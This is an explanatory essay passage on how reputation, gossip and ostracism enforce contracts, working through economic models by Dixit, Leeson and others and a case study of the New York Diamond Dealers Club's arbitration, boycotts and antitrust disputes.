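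Suppose Carol hears that Dan cheated twice. She should cheat him, but that will count against her own record, so she'll want to cheat where she gains most. If she gains more by cheating an honest partner than by protecting herself from a cheat, she'll cheat honest partners instead of Dan, and punishment breaks down. If protecting herself is worth more, cooperation can last. People then trade honestly with anyone whose known record is clean and cheat anyone with two or more known offences, and some also cheat partners with only one. In the invented trade both gains are 2, exactly on the boundary between these cases. Heller and Mohlin found that the problem disappears if others learn only how Carol treated honest partners. The blacklists needed the same change.

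All this assumes that people can't tamper with information about themselves. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studied strangers who can add or remove entries in their own records. He found that people who expect to stay long enough almost never cooperate, even though a long horizon usually supports honesty. Tampering is harder in the blacklist model because the victims themselves remember the fraud.

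### How small is small?

These conditions depend on N only in combination with other factors. Suppose Ann's patience stays at 0.9 a month but she trades more often. Trading weekly, counting four trades to a month, raises δ from one trade to the next to about 0.974, and trading daily raises it to about 0.996. With the temptation still at 2, the limits change as follows.

| How often each person trades | Most partners that two-party enforcement can support | Largest population in which gossip keeps Ann honest |
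|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 4 | About 25 |
| Once a week | 18 | Tens of thousands |
| Once a day | 142 | No practical limit |

The last column assumes that people meet at random and pass on everything they hear at every meeting, so it is far too optimistic for a real town. But comparing the rows shows that how often people meet matters as well as how many of them there are. Twenty-five farmers who see each other monthly could have more trouble excluding a cheat than several hundred stallholders who share a market every morning. Likewise, a city merchant may in effect belong to a small community if the people who could hire him all talk to each other weekly.

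People who want a fixed number often cite 150, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed in 1992 as the size of group in which a person can maintain stable relationships. He had found that primates with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. He extrapolated this relationship to humans and got 148, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 100 to 231. Dunbar has since pointed to villages and military companies of roughly that size.

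Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated Dunbar's analysis in 2021 with newer data and several statistical methods. Their average estimates ranged from 16 to 109, with 95 per cent intervals of 4 to 520 for one kind of method and 2 to 336 for another. They concluded that naming any one number is futile. H. Russell Bernard and Peter Killworth estimated from surveys in the United States that people have about 290 social ties on average, roughly twice Dunbar's figure, although they counted ties differently.

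Even if 150 were right, it would limit how many people Ann can keep up with, not how many can enforce a promise. The table's limit for two-party enforcement among people who trade daily, 142 partners, is close to 150 only by coincidence. If the temptation were 1, the limit would be 284.

A limit on memory would affect gossip more directly, since someone has to remember who is in disgrace. But a trader can avoid cheats by remembering only their names. If one person in a hundred cheats, that means about ten names in a town of 1,000 and about 150 in a town of 15,000. She also needs to be sure that a stranger is giving his real name.

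## Why exclusion weakens with distance

People deal mostly with those near them, whereas under random matching a trader is as likely to meet someone from the far side of the city as her next-door neighbour. News of a fraud also tends to reach the victim's neighbours first. Dixit's 2003 model includes both patterns and shows how far from home people will keep their agreements.

In the lecture slides *Economic Governance 2*, Dixit (2007) models traders spaced evenly around a circle with a circumference of 2L. Nobody is more than L away from anybody else, so L measures the size of their world. The chance of meeting someone at distance x is proportional to e^(−αx), where e is about 2.718, so a higher α means that people meet mostly their neighbours. The chance that news of a fraud reaches someone at distance y from the victim is e^(−βy). The gain from an honest trade grows in proportion to e^(θx),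 because people who are more different often have more to offer each other. Distance can mean miles, but as Masten and Prüfer point out in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (2014), it can also stand for differences in kinship, culture, technology or expertise.

Trading lasts for two periods. In the first, each person meets a partner by chance and both choose whether to be honest. In the second, each meets someone new, who treats a cheat worse if they have heard about the fraud. The same two people almost never meet twice, so the punishment depends entirely on other people hearing about the fraud.

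Suppose Ann meets Bob at distance x. She deals honestly if she would gain less by cheating him than she expects to lose in the second period. That loss is the sum, over everyone on the circle she might meet next, of the chance of meeting them times the chance they have heard that she cheated Bob times the amount she loses if they have. If Bob lives nearby, the people most likely to hear his complaint are also those she is most likely to meet, but if he lives far away, they are people she rarely meets. So traders are honest with partners up to some distance X and cheat those beyond it. In a small enough world, X equals L, the greatest possible distance between two traders, and everyone is honest with everyone.

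### What a larger world can cost

Averaged over everyone Ann might meet, the extra gain from honesty that reaches distance X is

V(X, L) = (α/γ) × (1 − e^(−γX)) / (1 − e^(−αL)),

where γ is short for α − θ, an honest trade with the nearest possible partner gains 1, and a meeting beyond X adds nothing. The rate α has to exceed θ. Otherwise the gains from distant partners would grow at least as fast as the chance of meeting them fell, and the average would rise without limit as the world grew.

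In a made-up example, let α be 2 and θ be 1. A partner one unit away then offers 2.7 times as much as a neighbour but is only about a seventh as likely to turn up. In a world of size 1 where everyone is honest, V is 1.46. If a new road enlarges the world to size 3 but honesty still reaches only distance 1, some of Ann's meetings are with people she can't trust. V falls to 1.27, so she is worse off even though she has many more possible partners.

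An outside enforcer, such as a court, could make people honest at every distance. That would raise V to 1.91, less the cost of enforcement, c. In the larger world, the court is worth having if c is below 0.64, but the larger world with a court is better than the old small world without one only if c is below 0.44. If c is between 0.44 and 0.64, Ann and her neighbours are right to set up the court, but they would have been better off without the road. In his slides, Dixit jokingly calls this kind of result an "anti-globalization theorem".

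### Where honesty stops

The formula for V takes X as given, so it can't be used to work out how far honesty extends or at what size a world stops being fully honest. Both depend on the incentive condition.

Dixit's own condition is complicated, but a simplified version shows how it works. Keep α at 2 and θ at 1, and let β be 2, so that news fades with distance as fast as meetings do. Suppose also that the gain from cheating grows in proportion to the size of the trade, and that meeting someone who knows she is a cheat costs Ann about five times what she could gain by cheating in a trade of the same size. The loss is large because the second period stands for the rest of her working life. If Bob lives directly opposite Ann, she is honest with him as long as

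e^L ≤ 10.1/(e^L + 1).

The left side is proportional to her gain from cheating, and the right side to her expected loss. They are equal when L is 1, so the critical size in this example is 1. In larger worlds, honesty extends over a shorter distance than it does at the critical size. The last column assumes a court that costs 0.6.

| Size of the world, L | How far honesty reaches, X | V without a court | V with a court, less 0.6 |
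|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| Very large | 0.83 | 1.13 | 1.40 |

To see why honesty declines beyond the critical size, suppose the community is exactly that size, Bob lives opposite Ann, and Carol lives right beside Bob. If Ann cheats Bob, Carol is almost certain to hear. If newcomers then settle between Bob and Carol, both still live at distance 1 from Ann, but in opposite directions. Carol may no longer hear that Ann cheated Bob, which makes cheating him safer. But Ann may now meet the newcomers, who live near Bob and offer larger gains than anyone she could meet before, and cheating Bob puts those trades at risk.

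Dixit uses numerical calculations to show that, for plausible values of the rates, Carol's ignorance matters more than the newcomers' trade. Honesty therefore retreats in the cases he tried, but it may not if news fades slowly compared with the growth in gains. If β were 0 in the example, everyone would hear of every fraud, the critical size would be about 2.21, and beyond that size honesty would reach slightly farther as the world grew, up to about 2.31.

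The fall in V is more robust, because it requires only that the distance over which people deal honestly not grow much as the world grows. When the road opened, that distance stayed exactly the same and V still fell.

Dixit's claim that middle-sized worlds fare worst follows from comparing the last two columns. A world of size 2 is too large for gossip to keep everyone honest, but its people meet too few distant partners for a court costing 0.6 to be worthwhile. They get 1.16 with or without the court, less than people in the honest world of size 1 or in a very large world with a court. If c is above about 0.54, no world with a court gets back to 1.46, however large it is. The claim needs qualifying for very small worlds, because in the example a world less than about a third of the critical size does worse than the world of size 2. Its members are too similar to gain much from each other.

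The rates and V don't depend on how many people live on the circle. Masten and Prüfer note that enlarging the world has the same effect as shrinking the unit in which people measure distance, so a community can become too large for ostracism to work without gaining members. This might happen if it split into two congregations that rarely talked to each other. Better communication can make a community effectively smaller. In the example, halving β, as a better postal service might, raises the critical size from 1 to 1.34.

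Masten and Prüfer also consider gains that fall with distance, as they would if carrying goods were expensive or strangers struggled to understand each other. There is then almost no reason to have a court. If θ were −1 in the world of size 3, honesty up to distance 1 would already secure all but 0.03 of the possible gain. They argue that better ships lowered the costs and risks of long-distance trade in medieval Europe, and that this change at first favoured enforcement by communities of merchants and later undermined it.

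They also found that a court weakens the community's own enforcement. When a court protects them, some people will trade with a known cheat they would otherwise refuse, so the cheat loses less by being found out. Dixit's comparison of the two systems leaves out this effect.

Dixit's model also compares worlds of different sizes rather than following one world as it grows. He lists this as a shortcoming, because people who have always relied on gossip may fail to agree on a court even when they need one. The model holds the rates fixed, whereas traders with more at stake might improve their rules. Anderson (2008), in *Does Trade Foster Contract Enforcement?*, modelled traders who can improve their rules, and found that growing trade can either strengthen or weaken enforcement.

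Dixit (2004) uses the Maghribi traders as his historical example of how exclusion weakens with distance. *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, which proposes linking local markets as a remedy, describes how they had to spread news by writing to each trader separately, and how a reader had to know the writer well enough to believe him. When political and military changes opened new parts of the Mediterranean to trade, the traders looked for other Maghribis there to act as agents, and these became harder to find. This fits the model, but it depends on Greif's account of the group, and his critics dispute the group's boundaries more than any other part of that account.

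### Signals between strangers

The economist Peter Leeson accepts that boycotts break down in large and varied populations, but denies that their members need a government to trade with each other. People can't change their location on the circle in Dixit's model, whereas *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* (Leeson 2008) treats social distance as something people choose. Before trading with a group, a stranger can learn its language, follow its customs or join its religion.

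This helps because an honest trader can expect to earn back the cost through repeated trade, and a cheat can't. Suppose a stranger from another town can make the invented trade with a member of Ann's community. Leeson assumes that people within a community hear about a fraud and never deal with the cheat again, so a cheat gets 3 once and nothing more. An honest stranger with a discount factor of 0.9 can expect trade worth 10, counting today's. If learning the community's ways costs 4, a cheat would lose 1 overall and the honest stranger would gain 6. Any cost between 3 and 10 keeps cheats away, so the community can trust anyone who has paid it.

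Ostracism still helps enforce contracts by limiting the cheat to a single fraud, and the signal makes up only for the lack of news between communities. The stranger has in effect moved closer to Ann on Dixit's circle. He gains from this if he keeps whatever made him worth trading with, as a salt merchant does if he changes his religion but still has salt to sell.

The argument is weaker if cheats are patient. In Leeson's model all cheats are impatient, which is why they won't invest in fitting in. But a patient swindler who learned a widely spoken language could defraud a different town every month. With a discount factor of 0.9, those frauds would be worth 30 to him, three times what an honest trader earns. A signal keeps him out only if it is of little use elsewhere, as marrying into a family might be.

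Leeson (2005), in *Endogenizing fractionalization*, uses evidence from trade between different peoples in precolonial Africa to argue that traders made themselves more like the people they wanted to deal with. He argues that colonial institutions then made these signals harder to read, which discouraged trade between groups and contributed to Africa's poor economic growth. In his view, ethnic division was therefore partly a result of bad institutions as well as a cause of them. This implies that people can reduce the social distance between them when they have reason to, which would count against any model that treats distance as fixed. However, colonial rule also changed borders, taxes and trade routes, so a later decline in trade between groups wouldn't show that harder-to-read signals caused it.

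Signals weren't enough everywhere, either. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes middlemen in late precolonial west central Africa who were strong enough to rob the producers they dealt with. The producers relied instead on credit and on demanding tribute from the middlemen. Traders in Dixit's model can cheat each other but can't raid each other, so the model doesn't cover this kind of trade either.

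An earlier version of Leeson's *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* drew its evidence from medieval merchants. A Florentine handbook of the early fourteenth century advised westerners who wanted to trade with China to let their beards grow, hire interpreters and take servants who spoke the Cumanic language. Another Florentine recommended modest colours and a dull appearance. Leeson reads such advice as a guide to signalling honesty, but a signal has to cost more than a cheat could gain by one fraud, and a swindler can grow a beard as easily as anyone else. Interpreters are useful to any merchant, honest or not. Marriage into another community and citizenship of a second country, which Leeson also mentions, fit his theory much better, because they require a large investment that is hard to take elsewhere.

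Leeson makes his broadest claim about international trade, noting that world exports passed $9 trillion in 2003 although there is almost no formal legal system above the state. But that total doesn't show how much trade people avoided because they feared fraud. Dixit's model also allows for a great deal of trade without government, since a very large world with no court still gets 1.13 of a possible 2 in the invented example.

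Leeson's *Contracts without Government* describes the law merchant, a body of customary rules that medieval merchants developed. Private arbitrators settled disputes under these rules, and a trader who ignored a ruling lost business. By the early 1990s, at least 90 per cent of international trade contracts contained an arbitration clause. Research that Leeson cites found that losing parties voluntarily obeyed the great majority of awards.

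Arbitration of this kind fits Dixit's model better than Leeson's signalling argument does. An arbitrator investigates a fraud and gives distant traders a finding they can believe, which makes news fade more slowly. Organisations such as the International Chamber of Commerce do this for a fee. In the model, they lower β or provide cheap outside enforcement, which needn't come from a state. The evidence also doesn't show that reputation works alone. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in member countries generally have to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so a company that pays promptly may be avoiding a lawsuit as much as a boycott.

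## What expulsion costs: outside options and the diamond trade

In the calculations so far, a trader whom everyone shunned earned nothing for the rest of her life. Real outcasts usually earn something by moving to another town, taking a job or selling to strangers for cash. Economists call what a person could earn elsewhere her outside option, and the better it is, the less she fears exclusion.

Suppose Ann could earn w a month after being expelled, when an honest trade in her own community is worth 1. Cheating then costs her 1 − w a month instead of 1. With δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 9 × (1 − w) today, which exceeds the 2 she gains by cheating only if w is below about 0.78. If she could earn 0.8 elsewhere, she would lose 1.8 and gain 2, so she would cheat even if everyone heard at once and expelled her permanently.

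Members of the same community can have very different outside options. The threat of expulsion may keep most stallholders honest but fail to deter one whose brother owns a shop in the next town.

The economist Rachel Kranton argued in 1996 that markets can undermine exchange between people who know each other. The more people use an open market, the easier it is to find what you need there, and the less it hurts to lose a regular partner. To simplify her argument, suppose w equals the share of people who use the market. Regular partners can then trust each other until that share reaches about 78 per cent. Beyond that point personal exchange collapses, even if it served people better. But personal exchange can also outlast its usefulness. If almost everyone deals only with regular partners, the market has too few traders to be worth using, so nobody switches to it.

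### The price of a fresh start

An outcast's best outside option is a new partner who trusts her at once. She then loses nothing by cheating and could take 3 from a different person every month. Everyone else could do the same, so instant trust in strangers can't last.

A waiting period can solve this. Suppose new partners don't trade at all for their first T months and then trade honestly. Someone who has finished waiting earns 1 a month if she stays honest. If she cheats, she gets 1 + g now, nothing for T months and then 1 a month again with a new partner. As a discounted monthly average, honesty is worth 1 and cheating is worth (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ^(T+1). She therefore stays honest if

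δ^(T+1) ≤ δ − (1 − δ)g.

In the invented trade the right-hand side is 0.7. Since 0.9³ is 0.73 and 0.9⁴ is 0.66, the wait must be three months. A newcomer's average gain is 0.73 instead of 1, so she loses more than a quarter of the value of trading even though she has never cheated anyone. The required wait grows quickly as the temptation to cheat rises.

| Temptation, g | Months of waiting needed | A newcomer's average monthly gain |
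|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 21 | 0.11 |
| 9 or more | No wait is long enough | – |

Each new pair would gain by ignoring the rule. If everyone else insists on a three-month wait, Ann and a new partner can safely trust each other at once, because whichever of them cheated would have to wait three months to trade with anyone else. But if every pair made this exception, nobody would have to wait, and the threat that deters cheating would disappear. This is a reason for a club to set the terms of entry rather than leave them to each pair of traders.

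A club could also charge an entry fee. If newcomers could trade at once after paying, a fee of about 2.2 would be enough to deter cheating in the invented trade, because a cheat would have to pay it again. Making newcomers wait prevents trades that would have benefited both sides. A fee only moves money from one person to another, but it keeps out people who can't raise the money.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied the same problem in 2001 for people who can change their names freely, as they often can on the internet. In their model, newcomers put up with poor treatment from people with established reputations. They proved that if people sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population can support much more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers therefore suffer because others can freely shed a bad name. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees and free names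 that each person can obtain only once. Among people who meet face to face, a photograph identifies someone much as an irreplaceable name would.

### Diamonds on credit

For decades, the dealers around 47th Street in New York handed each other diamonds on a handshake, though by this reasoning diamonds should be among the hardest goods to trade on trust. A dealer can carry a fortune in one pocket, and once he has left the country, he can sell the stones almost anywhere without anyone tracing them. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes how the dealers made this kind of trade work.

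Diamond dealers needed credit because they had to buy stones well before they could sell them. De Beers, the mining company, then controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's supply of rough diamonds and sold them in boxes to between 150 and 200 chosen dealers. These dealers had to pay in full within seven days, although it took three or four months to sort, cut, polish and sell the contents of a box. Banks lent to them readily, because access to De Beers was close to a guarantee of success. Dealers further down the chain found it harder to borrow from banks, so they bought on credit from other dealers, promising to pay in 30 or 60 days, roughly the time it takes to cut a stone.

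Dealers closed a sale by shaking hands and saying *mazel u'broche*, "luck and blessing". The words bound them under the rules of the Diamond Dealers Club, the largest of the American trading clubs, or bourses. It had about 2,000 members, and 700 to 800 dealers used it each day. Daily contact makes honesty easier to sustain in a group that large, but an Israeli dealer told Bernstein that small groups within a bourse traded mainly among themselves, each with its own idea of what was ethical.

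Joining was slow and expensive. An applicant needed two years' experience in the industry, and the club posted his photograph for ten days so that members could object. He then paid $5,000, plus $1,000 a year, and spent two years on probation, during which the board could end his membership for any reason. The club relaxed its rules for members' children and admitted members' widows automatically, without charging the entrance fee.

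Members also promised to take their disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators, who were fellow dealers, instead of to court. They filed about 150 complaints a year, of which 30 to 40 reached a judgment. The arbitrators gave no reasons for their decisions, and if the loser paid promptly, the club kept the case secret. If he hadn't paid within ten working days, the club posted the decision and his photograph on its wall and told the other bourses around the world. By 1992 there were 20 bourses in all, and each agreed to enforce the others' judgments.

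The club therefore publicised refusals to pay rather than every broken promise. The threat of exclusion served mainly to make people pay compensation, as it does in Harbord's account of medieval merchants. Arbitration also helped with two weaknesses of ordinary gossip. In Ali and Miller's analysis, victims who both buy and sell, as dealers do, have a reason to hide their losses, but a dealer who complained to the club could win his money back. False accusations were also less useful as threats, because the arbitrators investigated before the club told anyone. In one case, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone and later remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

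The arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them. Bernstein explains that an expelled member may feel he has nothing left to lose and so may challenge the club in court, whereas a suspended member still wants to come back.

The club's by-laws didn't forbid members to trade with someone it had expelled. Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, says members avoided such people anyway, because dealing with a defaulter would have damaged their own reputations. He adds that dealers were more lenient with people who failed to pay because of a miscalculation or other honest error.

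Bernstein and Richman disagree about why the dealers avoided the courts. Bernstein stresses that courts would undercompensate them. A lawsuit in New York could take up to three years, and judges were reluctant to award lost profits, even though a dealer left short of cash might lose profits on several later deals. Richman (2002), in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, argues that the main problem is that a thief can flee abroad with the stones, out of any court's reach. Quicker and more generous courts would bring dealers back if Bernstein is right, but would make little difference to the worst kind of theft if Richman is.

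### What a dealer loses besides trade

Richman also argues that concern for reputation can't be what keeps diamond dealers honest, because the gain from a single theft far exceeds the future profits a dealer would lose.

In the units of the invented trade, suppose a dealer earns 1 a month from honest business, so his future trade is worth 9, and he could gain 15 by stealing stones he holds. The threat of expulsion from the trade alone wouldn't stop him. But if he also lost friends, standing and help in illness that were worth 0.7 a month to him, he would lose another 6.3, or 15.3 in all, and he would pay for the stones.

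Diamond dealers did have such things to lose. The club had a synagogue, kosher restaurants and a benevolent fund, and its committees visited sick members and their families. Synagogues gave honours to respected members and withheld them from others. If a dealer ignored an award, the arbitrators sometimes took the case to a rabbinical court, which could ban him from the Jewish community. Expelled members had poor outside options because they could hardly replace all this by moving. Richman notes that even one Jewish sect's services are no substitute for another's. Dealers who had lived among the same neighbours all their lives had the most to lose.

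Richman distinguishes two groups. The first, ultra-Orthodox Jews, mostly worked as cutters and brokers, who handle other people's stones. He argues that they value belonging to their community as much as wealth, so others can trust them with diamonds worth far more than they will ever earn in commissions or wages. The second, dealers who bought on credit, usually came from families already in the business. A newcomer could seldom get credit without a relative to vouch for him, and a dealer could pass his good reputation on to his children.

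Inheritance helps keep a dealer honest in the last deal of his career, when he has no more business of his own to lose. If his daughter would earn 1 a month from the business, and he cares half as much about her income as about his own, ruining the family name would cost him 4.5. That would deter him from an ordinary fraud worth 2, but not from a theft worth 15. Bernstein reports that dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auction, partly to reduce the risk of a broken agreement, which suggests that even they thought reputation could not protect every deal.

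Bernstein described these social ties as remnants of something once more important, and expected information technology to replace much of their function. Richman considers them central. He points out that Palanpuri Jains, members of a close-knit religious minority from Gujarat in India, gained about 10 per cent of New York's diamond market even though the trade was closed to most outsiders. They had strong community sanctions, as his theory predicts. However, they also had a long tradition of cutting gems and access to cheap labour in India, so their success doesn't show which advantage mattered most.

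### The cost of a closed trade

A group that can ruin people by expelling them can also use that power for purposes other than enforcing contracts. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give the example of a guild that uses it to keep prices high. Richman cites the German Hansa, a medieval league of merchants that at first helped enforce contracts and gradually became a monopoly.

Closed groups also lose whatever outsiders would have brought them. In *Persistent Parochialism* (2004), Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that members of ethnic trading networks gain trust but give up profitable dealings with others. Richman accepts that being closed did the diamond trade serious harm, since it couldn't recruit talented people from business schools and had little contact with most of the customers who eventually wore its stones. He quotes Chaim Even-Zohar, a journalist and analyst of the industry, who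 called its supply chain opaque, fragmented and complacent.

The threat of expulsion can shift losses onto outsiders. When the Israeli firm Zvi Gal Diamonds went bankrupt, it quickly settled its debts to other diamond traders, according to IDEX Online. Its bank went to court and appointed a receiver, who found that the stones were already gone. The bank complained that the firm had favoured some creditors. A dealer who wants to stay in the trade has good reason to favour fellow dealers, who can shun him, over a bank, which can only sue.

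The Diamond Dealers Club has also used its powers against dealers who had broken no contract. In 1949, when more than 80 per cent of its members were refugees from Belgium and the Netherlands or relatives of Nazi victims, its board resolved to post the names of any who traded in German goods. The US Department of Justice sued over the boycott in 1952. The club argued that its members were expressing their horror at genocide, but eventually pleaded no contest, and the court fined it and a smaller club $250.

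The club's quarrel with Martin Rapaport was more commercial. Rapaport, a dealer, began publishing a weekly list of diamond prices in 1978, and other members complained that his prices were too low. A Jewish religious court ordered him to stop, under threat of excommunication. After he criticised the trade's ethics in a magazine, the club's board expelled him. He sued for $55 million, and in 1984 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, began investigating whether the club was obstructing the spread of price information. The two sides settled in 1986, and the club readmitted Rapaport. Members elected him a director the same year.

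Bernstein concludes that the expulsion failed because Rapaport hadn't broken any contract, and dealers shun people only for conduct that matters to them as trading partners. If so, the market limits how far a club can abuse its power. Richman is more pessimistic, concluding that the trade's leaders will use exclusion against innovators. The club was facing a large lawsuit and a federal investigation when it gave way, so the outcome doesn't show that the market alone would have protected Rapaport.

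The third case involved an outsider, Brett Stettner, a jeweller from Galveston, Texas. In 2002 he left a flawless 25.4-carat diamond with Boruch Twersky, a club member, for advice on cutting it. The diamond was worth between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. When Stettner asked for it back, Twersky said it was security for other stones that Stettner had bought on credit. Stettner sued in a New York court, and Twersky replied that only the club could hear the case. The club's chairman, who had a separate disagreement with Stettner, testified for Twersky, so Stettner had good reason to doubt that the club's arbitrators would treat him fairly. The court kept the case and ordered Twersky to return the diamond.

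### Boycotts and competition law

Under American competition law, the diamond dealers' system looks much like a conspiracy. Courts have often treated an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone as illegal "per se", meaning they do not consider whether it did any good.

Two old US Supreme Court decisions involved practices especially close to the diamond club's. In 1914 the Court ruled against lumber retailers who had circulated a list of wholesalers that sold directly to consumers, because the list could only be an invitation to boycott those wholesalers. The club's wall of photographs is comparable to that list. In 1941 the Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to supply shops that stocked copies of their designs. It held that the members had no right to punish copying this way, even if copying were unlawful in every state. By that reasoning,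 dealers couldn't excuse a boycott by showing that its target owed them money.

Other decisions are more favourable to the diamond dealers' club. In 1925 the Court let cement manufacturers share information about customers who were abusing their contracts. But the manufacturers used the information to cancel particular contracts, whereas the diamond dealers stop all business with the defaulter. In 1985 the Court held that expelling a member from a buying co-operative was not automatically illegal unless the co-operative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed. That ruling may not help the club, since Richman puts its members' share of the diamonds entering the United States at more than 95 per cent. In 1998 the Court said that only certain boycotts were automatically illegal, but it didn't declare the others legal.

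The dealers' simplest defence is that they never agreed to boycott anyone, because the by-laws require only that the club announce the default. Richman thinks this defence is weak, because courts can infer an agreement when competitors all do something that none of them would profit from doing alone. He believes that refusing a profitable trade with an outcast is an example.

A better answer may come from Greif's model, in which merchants avoid a defaulter because he has less to lose by cheating again. If diamond dealers do the same, each is making his own judgement about credit, and courts have allowed competitors to share credit histories when each then decides independently. The legal question therefore depends partly on whether dealers join a boycott for their own good or because others would punish them for staying out. In Richman's account they have both motives, since a defaulter is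 a bad risk and dealing with him harms a dealer's own reputation.

Richman's main proposal is that courts should weigh a boycott's benefits against its harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason, and should count "court failure" as one of the justifications. If courts can't make people pay for diamonds, traders need another way to enforce payment, and he compares three.

| | Keeps stones safe | Open to outsiders | Rewards each trader's own effort |
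|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dealers who rely on courts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent dealers who boycott cheats | Yes | No | Yes |
| One large firm with employees | Yes | Yes | No |

Large firms handle diamonds in mining and in much of the cutting, but they watch their workers closely. Some mines keep diamond handling to rooms fitted with X-ray machines, and thieves at one Namibian mine still smuggled stones out on homing pigeons. In the wholesale trade, each stone is slightly different, and a dealer makes money by finding the buyer who values it most. A supervised employee would have less reason to look for that buyer. Richman therefore concludes that boycotts are the best of the three for this part of the industry.

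This conclusion holds only if closure does less harm in the diamond trade than it would elsewhere. Richman gives several reasons to think it does. Nearly 2,000 members would find it hard to fix prices, other bourses and internet sellers compete with the club, and a trade in which dealers inspect stones one by one has little room for innovation. The last reason fits poorly with his own account of Rapaport, whose price list was an innovation that the club's leaders tried to stop and that dealers around the world came to use.

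His test would still separate the cases sensibly, because a court would allow the dealers to shun someone for refusing to pay an award but not for publishing prices. Foer (2019), a former jewellery industry chief executive with a background in competition law, examined the same argument in *An Essay on Diamonds, Trust, and Antitrust*, after Richman had developed it in a book, *Stateless Commerce*. Foer added the viewpoint of retailers, since Richman's analysis deals mainly with earlier stages of the supply chain.

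### Trust wears thin

The Jewish diamond networks were already in trouble by 2009, when Richman wrote that they had lasted for nearly a thousand years and took this as evidence that they worked better than their competitors. His *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) describes how merchants had come to trust each other less in recent years and had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

Dealers had been complaining about arbitration for some time. Even-Zohar (2008), in *Arbitration Justice in Absentia*, reported that a New York club panel had given a $640,000 judgment against a dealer who wasn't there. Richman cites several similar disputes in which the losing side, usually from another bourse, said it hadn't received fair notice. Some dealers believed that Israeli and New York panels always ruled against each other's dealers. Even-Zohar told Richman in 2008 that people were resigning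 from the New York club to avoid being forced into arbitration there.

Such resignations undermine the system. A member used to gain from his promise to accept arbitration because it made other dealers willing to trust him. If he expects biased judgments, the promise becomes a risk, and the most careful dealers may leave first. Dealers can then infer less from membership about who is trustworthy, so a member loses less if he is expelled.

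Honest dealing had also become less profitable. Bernstein explains that in the late 1970s the Gemological Institute of America began to issue certificates grading polished stones. Certificates and published prices let people with little expertise enter the trade, which increased competition and reduced profit margins. In the invented trade, suppose a theft still brings 3 but an honest deal brings only m. With δ = 0.9, honesty is at least as profitable as theft only if 3 − m is no more than 9m, so m has to be at least 0.3. If profits from honest deals fell by more than 70 per cent, exclusion alone would no longer deter theft, however closely members watched each other. Nobody has shown that margins in New York fell that far, but even a smaller fall would have weakened the threat.

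Much of the business also moved away. In the 1980s Palanpuri merchants built up large cutting operations in India, and Richman, in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, reports that nine out of ten diamonds were later polished there. Israel's cutting industry declined, and many Indian merchants settled in Antwerp. Richman observes that the shift was partly a victory for community enforcement, because people who had always traded beyond the reach of courts were well prepared to trade across borders. But it also gave dealers more places to trade outside the older networks, which probably made a bad reputation in New York less damaging.

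More dealers were now turning to banks and courts, a shift Richman had already noticed in 2009. National Jeweler's *Diamond co. says financing troubles led to Chap. 11* (2014) reported that a New York diamond dealer and its manufacturing firm had sought protection from creditors in federal bankruptcy court. They blamed their troubles partly on losing their long-standing lender, Bank Leumi, which had left the diamond business. The old club rules suspended any member who filed for bankruptcy and required him to arrange to repay every debt in full.

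New technology has created new ways to cheat. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers of $460,000* that prosecutors had charged a dealer with keeping other dealers' diamonds and returning laboratory-grown fakes. If the charge is true, neither the trade's customs nor the threat to his reputation stopped him.

The clubs have tried to fix their tribunals. According to the trade magazine JCK, Israel's diamond exchange decided to have a retired judge preside over arbitrations worth $400,000 or more. Shmuel Schnitzer, the chairman of the Israel Diamond Institute, hoped a neutral judge would restore confidence. In the same report, Ben Kinzler, a lawyer who had handled many such cases, said New York's club had done a great job of making its arbitration credible again.

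The New York club still had a managing director, by-laws and a tribunal in late 2025, when its powers came before a judge in *Elegant Jewelry NY, Inc. v Australian Diamond Supply, Ltd* (New York Supreme Court, 2026). The buyer of a 15.88-carat diamond had taken a claim to the club in March 2025, saying that the stone was stolen and seeking the return of the $794,000 it had cost. The owner of the company that had sold the stone asked the court to stop the arbitration.

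Hanono joined the club in 2015 and resigned by email in August 2018, saying that he hadn't used its services for some time. The managing director replied, "confirmed receipt". Under the by-laws, a former member has to arbitrate only disputes that began at least partly before he resigned, and this sale took place in September 2022. On January 12, 2026, the judge permanently barred the buyer from pursuing the claim at the club, without deciding whether the diamond was stolen.

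The ruling confirms that the club's rules still bind its members, but that members can escape them for later deals by resigning by email. Bernstein had described membership as an important economic advantage, and Richman had thought that dealers excluded by the club were shut out of the business. Hanono left without being expelled, so his reputation may not have suffered. Still, four years later his company sold a diamond for $794,000 to a company whose owner was then a member of the club.

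## Evidence from small societies and villages

Field researchers report exclusion in foraging camps, but much less often than criticism and mockery, and seldom because somebody broke a bargain. If exclusion keeps people to their obligations anywhere, it should do so in these camps. They lack the by-laws, arbitrators and wall for photographs of defaulters that the diamond dealers had, but people there see the same few neighbours every day and soon hear about any quarrel.

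### Criticism in a foraging camp

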